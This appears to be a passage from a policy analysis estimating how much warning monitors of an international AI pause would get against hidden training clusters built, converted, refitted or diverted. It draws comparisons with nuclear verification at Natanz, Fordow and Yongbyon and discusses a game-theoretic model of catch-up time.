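Enrichment plants need equipment with few other uses. Hecker's list includes special steel, ring magnets, frequency converters and vacuum equipment. Such purchases helped American analysts recognise Natanz. AI chips are also hard to make, but companies sell millions of them to lawful customers, so a purchase looks suspicious only if someone is tracking where the chips end up. The transformers and chillers in a data center are ordinary industrial goods.

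Uranium also leaves traces. The IAEA had found particles of highly enriched uranium in samples from the Natanz pilot plant by 11 June 2003, two weeks before Iran fed any uranium into its centrifuges there (IAEA 2003). The particles had presumably arrived with the equipment. Iran took such tests seriously enough to refuse sampling at a workshop in Tehran and renovate part of it to hide that nuclear material had been used there. A forbidden training run leaves no such residue. It may leave logs and a finished model, but the operator can delete the logs and copy the model elsewhere.

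The biggest difference from nuclear sites is that a large AI cluster is normally legal, and even one with 100,000 H100s can be an ordinary commercial project. A secret enrichment plant has few innocent explanations, and Albright and Hinderstein wrote in 2003 that only about ten countries had Iran's centrifuge capability. American officials could use Fordow's size as evidence, since 3,000 centrifuges were too few for commercial fuel but enough for a bomb or two a year.

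The size of large AI clusters makes them harder to hide than centrifuge halls. By Hecker's estimates, the two halls at Yongbyon covered 1,200 to 1,500 square metres, a smaller area than a 10 MW data center. A cluster of 100,000 H100s uses well over 100 MW, so a factory roof wouldn't hide all its equipment. Yongbyon is therefore a better guide to small clusters, and to refits of sites that already have power, than to a conversion as large as Colossus.

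As at Yongbyon, monitors who know those sites well can still miss a complete change of use indoors, so an agreement needs repeated inspections of buildings that already have power.

The IAEA's way of scheduling inspections can also be applied to AI data centers. The time between visits to a declared cluster would be no longer than the operator would need to complete a forbidden job. For a cluster the size of Colossus 1, a limit of 10²⁷ operations would require a visit at least every 53 days. A limit of 10²⁴ would require one every hour or so, which only permanent monitoring could achieve.

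The United States could wait about three years for better evidence about Fordow because, as one official put it, "it takes years to build these facilities". A government that waited even four months for better evidence about a converted factory could find an AI cluster already running there. An AI agreement would therefore have to give monitors the right to inspect a site while its purpose is still in doubt.

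## How many months of warning does each route leave, and is that enough?

Based on the warning-time formula and mid-range assumptions, a monitor would get about 16 months of warning before a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents started running on newly cleared land. It would get two and a half months if the builder converted a factory, one month if the owner refitted a site that already had power, and none if the cluster was already running.

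### What goes into the calculation

The formula subtracts the observation delay, the recognition lag and the assessment time from the detection window. In the table, the low column pairs the fastest builder with the slowest monitor, and the high column pairs the slowest builder with the fastest monitor. All values are in months.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Measured or assumed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
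| Window, new construction | 16 | 20 | 33 | Measured at five campuses |
| Window, conversion | 5 | 6 | 8 | Measured at two sites of one company |
| Window, refit | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | Assumed, from other kinds of site |
| Window, diversion | 0 | 0 | 0 | Assumed, since switching takes hours or days |
| Observation delay | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Assumed, within the range of available images |
| Recognition lag | 7 | 2 | 1 | 7 measured at Abilene, the others assumed |
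| Assessment time | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | Assumed |

The five campuses are Abilene, New Carlisle, Fayetteville, Mount Pleasant and Waltham Cross. Each opened with at least 81 MW of IT power, enough to meet the whole target with chips like those at Abilene. Some other estimates of build time are shorter, and some are longer. Sightline Climate, a data firm, puts typical builds at 12 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center* gives 18 to 24 months for the shell alone in most US markets. Abilene's first shell took about seven months, so the longer estimate is a poor guide to how fast a builder in a hurry can work.

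The warning window for the first Colossus ends on the date when, according to Musk, all 100,000 chips were online, rather than at the partial launch in July.

The shortest observation delay is three days, which is about how often Epoch AI finds new low-resolution images, weather permitting. SynMax checks its projects weekly. An analyst who waited for the shell to be finished at Abilene would face a recognition lag of seven months, because most of the distinctive cooling equipment came later. The shorter lags assume a monitor that searches systematically and has some access to records.

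The estimate of assessment time has the weakest support. Even the slow case allows only three months, which may be far too short. The dispute over xAI's turbines lasted more than a year, and the United States gathered evidence on Fordow for about three years.

### The result

**This reference's own estimate: months of warning before 100,000 H100-equivalents are running**

| Route | Low | Middle | High | Share of the window lost to delays (middle case) |
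|---|---|---|---|---|
| New construction | 5.0 | 16.5 | 31.4 | 18% |
| Conversion | −6.0 | 2.5 | 6.4 | 58% |
| Refit | −8.0 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 78% |
| Diversion | −11.0 | −3.5 | −1.6 | All of it |

A negative number means the warning comes that many months after the cluster is ready. The low and high columns are extremes, because every input would have to shift the warning time in the same direction to reach them.

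A state that wants to cheat will probably build as fast as it can, so planners may do best to combine the fastest windows with the middle delays. That combination leaves 12.5 months of warning for new construction, 1.5 for a conversion and minus 0.5 for a refit.

The refit row is probably too optimistic because it uses the same recognition lag as the others. Analysts missed the change of use at Yongbyon for 19 months, and a refit would look similar from above. The diversion row is optimistic for a monitor outside the building, who may never see anything. Inspectors inside could cut the delay to days, but the warning time would still be below zero.

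### Why the same delay costs a short project more

Recognition and assessment delays depend mostly on the monitor, and they don't shrink when the builder works faster. If the two steps take three months together, the monitor has 21 months left in a two-year build but only one month left in a four-month conversion.

The first clear sign of a conversion may also come late. *The Factory That Changed Everything*, a commentator's history of xAI's Memphis site, says xAI built each of two substations in 97 days. A monitor who noticed the project when work on a substation began, and needed the middle-case 3.5 months, would finish about a week after the substation was complete. The monitor could save some time because a new substation next to a factory is easier to interpret than trucks in a car park. But xAI ran much of its first cluster on gas turbines, so a substation isn't a reliable starting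 point either.

### Which input changes the result most?

The next table starts from the middle case and changes one input at a time.

| Change | New construction | Conversion | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (middle case) | 16.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Recognition takes 7 months | 11.5 | −2.5 | −4.0 |
| Recognition takes 1 month | 17.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| A new image only once a month | 16.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
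| A new image every three days | 16.9 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| A public filing 8 months before work starts | 24.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

An early filing makes the biggest difference for new construction. The gap at Fayetteville was eight months, and a monitor with access to grid operators' files might get more warning. Electrical Contractor cites an estimate by the property firm JLL that American developers wait an average of four years for power after requesting it. If such a developer needed 20 months to build, the request could be 28 months old when clearing began. This would help only with builders who wait in the queue, and a government in a hurry would avoid the queue.

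The table counts no months of warning from early filings for conversions and refits. At Colossus, the public announcement came after work had started, and a cryptocurrency mine that stays within its existing power supply may file nothing at all. The recognition lag matters most for these routes, because the warning differs by six months between the lag's best and worst values. Taking images more often would add less than a month.

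Buying more images is therefore less useful than anything that tells an analyst where to look. People who know about the project could do that. Scher and Thiergart list spies, leaks, whistleblowers and official interviews among the methods for finding secret data centers, and rate them as highly feasible within a year. A tip from an electrician could cut the recognition lag to days, but analysts can't control when one arrives.

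### What would an agreement inherit?

The calculation so far assumes that monitoring begins before the project does. If an agreement were signed during a building boom, many projects would already be half built, and part of the warning time for each of them would have passed before monitoring began.

Arnold (2026), in *AI data center build advances at full speed*, reports that more than 23 GW of data center capacity was under construction worldwide at the end of September 2025, about three-quarters of it in the United States. The estimate comes from the research firm BloombergNEF and includes data centers that aren't for AI. Assuming half of this capacity is for AI, that half could hold about 140 clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents each, with chips like those at Abilene.

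Some of these clusters would open before a monitor could finish assessing them, which takes 3.5 months with the middle-case delays. If developers start projects at a steady rate and each takes 20 months, about 17 percent of the capacity under construction, or about 4 GW, is within 3.5 months of opening at any time. If half of that is for AI, it amounts to about 25 clusters of the target size. In a boom, recent starts outnumber older ones, so the true number would be somewhat lower.

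Published counts of capacity under construction differ widely. Sightline Climate estimated in February 2026 that about 5 GW of the roughly 12 GW due to open in the United States that year was under construction. SemiAnalysis called the basis of that estimate hugely flawed and "off by multiples". But even 5 GW of facility power would power 44 to 51 clusters if all of it went to AI.

Far more sites are planned. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie counts 331 GW of disclosed US capacity, about 40 percent of it under active development, according to the American Public Power Association. That 40 percent is more than 130 GW, far above any estimate of what is under construction, so most of it must still be at the planning stage. These projects have nearly all of their construction ahead of them, but a monitor that starts work at signature has already missed the months when an early filing would have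 helped.

Empty data centers offer little capacity. Vacancy in the main US markets fell to 1.4 percent of 10.9 GW in the first half of 2026 (Vincent 2026, *CBRE*). That leaves about 150 MW, less than two clusters would need, and it is probably spread across many buildings. Someone planning a refit would usually have to move out existing tenants or use a site such as a cryptocurrency mine.

One advantage of inherited sites is that many are already known. For example, Epoch AI lists the Stargate campus in Saline Township at zero current capacity and a projected 2.9 million H100-equivalents by late 2028, so an analyst would not need two months to recognise it. If an agreement had come into force when Abilene's first shell was complete, nine months of the window would have remained, and a monitor with no recognition lag would have had about 7.5 months of warning. If it had come into force when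 the first racks arrived, the warning would have been about six weeks.

The warning time for a stalled site is harder to estimate. SemiAnalysis reports that a site being developed by STACK Infrastructure and Oracle has slipped to 2029 because it has no gas pipeline. That date implies about three years of warning, but a government could shorten this considerably by giving the pipeline priority. A monitor should therefore judge an unfinished site by the work that remains rather than by its official opening date.

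Delaying an agreement makes the problem worse. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that pace, if signing were delayed by a year, the largest site would by then have more than three times as much computing capacity.

### How much time does a government need?

Whether the warning is enough depends on how the other parties respond. If they have paused their own AI programmes and kept the chips, they might restart within a month or two. Building a matching cluster would probably take them at least four to six months, which is how long the fastest conversion so far took. Sanctions and negotiations could take longer still.

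In the middle case, new construction leaves time for any of these. A conversion leaves 2.5 months, enough to restart a paused programme but not to build anything. A refit leaves one month, which is enough only if governments have agreed on their response beforehand.

In these comparisons, the deadline is the day the cluster starts running. Li Gan's November 2026 model uses the later deadline introduced at the outset, the day the cheating country catches up.

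In the model, two countries have agreed to pause, and the leader is six months ahead. The follower then secretly resumes work. It advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less and less as the follower gets closer. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the time it needs is:

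**catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ**

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. Gan takes the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's scenario and chooses the other values to fit. The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart.

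This window shrinks during the pause even if both countries comply. Gan assumes they keep adding chips, with computing power doubling every six months. Quadrupling computing power only doubles how fast a country can do research, so that speed doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating later begins from the same capability but moves faster. It would take 12 months to catch up if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.61 months if it started after one year, and 5.74 months if it started after two.

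The critical value of 6.89 months comes from comparing what monitoring must achieve with what countries will pay for it. Suppose monitoring catches a cheater at an average rate of *m* findings per month. Over a window of *w* months, it succeeds with this probability:

**chance of detection = 1 − e^(−mw)**

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1.0 for an open race. A cheater who is caught in time ends up in the race, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the monitoring level *m* times the catch-up time *w*, in months, reaches ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or 0.383. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*, and neither will give up more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding the race, so *m* can't exceed 0.0556. At that limit, deterring cheating requires a catch-up time of at least 6.89 months (0.383 ÷ 0.0556). The catch-up time drops below that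 after 18.9 months of pause, and from then on enough monitoring to deter cheating would reduce each country's payoff by more than the agreement adds.

The shortest window in which affordable monitoring can deter cheating is 6.89 months. That figure doesn't include the time a government needs to react, which shortens how long the agreement can hold. If the leader needs one month to restart, the agreement holds until month 14.8, and if it needs two, until month 10.9.

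Other changes matter even more. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement would hold at the original monitoring cost.

The model is more convincing about the direction of change than about the dates. Gan chose illustrative values for the payoffs and the monitoring cost, and says no evidence guides the values behind the payoffs. The model also assumes findings are always true and public, and that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. But in Gan's simulation, a leader that waits out a 36-month pause and then restarts still reaches the final milestone first, even though the follower has overtaken it in the meantime. If an agreement stopped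 the growth of computing power, the window would stay the same length.

In this model, monitoring can also deter cheating without detecting it reliably. At the start of the pause, the cheapest monitoring that deters cheating would have only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheater in time. Raising that chance to 90 percent would take about six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country would pay for. Wasil and colleagues want warning to be early and violations to be very likely to be detected, so Gan's threshold is too low by their standard.

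### Adding construction time to Gan's clock

Gan counts time from the start of the secret work and assumes the computing power is already in place. A state that first has to build or refit a cluster needs additional time, which the other parties can also use. This is an inference from the model, not something Gan calculates. The table applies this inference to a secret programme that starts running two years into a pause, using the middle-case inputs.

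| Route | Detection window (months) | Catch-up time (months) | Left to respond after 3.5 months of delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| New construction | 20 | 5.7 | 22.2 |
| Conversion | 6 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| Refit | 4.5 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Diversion | 0 | 5.7 | 2.2 |

The warning times are much longer than before because they now run until the cluster's owner catches up, rather than until the cluster opens. Any training run falls within the catch-up time, so a longer run gives the monitor more chances to detect the work but doesn't add to the total warning. Even diversion leaves about two months, which is enough for a government that can restart quickly.

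The three building routes may leave more time than the table suggests. Gan considers a follower that resumes its national programme. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be only a small part of a major power's computing capacity, so it would presumably take longer to catch up. Diversion isn't limited to a small share of that capacity, because a state could switch most of its declared chips at once.

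### Is an agreement only as strong as its shortest window?

A state that plans to cheat can also compare these times. It has little reason to spend 20 months building a new campus in view of satellites if it can refit a mine in four or five months, or change the jobs on a cluster it already runs. On this argument, the shortest warning time that the agreement leaves open is the one that matters.

Nuclear history gives the argument some support. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (Baker, 2023) reports that the inspection system before the 1990s concentrated on declared sites and failed to detect major violations. The strongest later systems have had no known major failures, although they faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating. However, the early system's gap in detection was at undeclared sites, where construction would have taken years. A cheater may care more about the chance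 of being caught than about how many months of warning inspectors would get.

Diversion leaves no warning, but it can happen only at sites the monitor already knows, so an agreement can put inspectors, cameras, power meters and network limits there in advance. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) think that verifying rules on data center-based AI could be possible within a few years, given serious effort. One scheme they describe would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centers and create a separate data center, trusted by all sides, to run checks without exposing private information.

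If such checks work, the negative warning time matters less. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents caught after a week would have done about 5 percent of a training run of 10²⁷ operations. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if inspectors are still in doubt, they can have a monitored site's electricity cut off from a single point. They rank the search for hidden capacity as the hardest part of enforcement, whereas window length alone would suggest the opposite order.

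The reply is persuasive for diversion, but only once the equipment is in place. Until then, an agreement would depend on inspectors and improvised measures at the sites that leave the least time to respond. The reply is also weaker if the limit is low, because a violation could then be complete before almost any inspector could react.

An agreement could treat refits similarly by requiring states to register every site with enough power for a large cluster, whatever its present use. The list might be manageable. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that on the order of fifty US industrial sites, excluding data centers and cryptocurrency mines, draw 150 MW or more on average. Adding the 137 known mines makes fewer than 200 places to visit. Ordinary data centers would add many more, as would industrial sites of around 100 MW, which could power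 the target cluster if the owner shut down the old business.

Conversions are harder to cover in advance. xAI's factory started with only 8 MW, so it would not have been on any register of sites that already have large power supplies. If an agreement guarded declared clusters and kept such a register, the quickest option left to a determined cheater would be to convert an ordinary factory and power it with turbines outside. The warning time that matters would then be the 2.5 months in the middle case.
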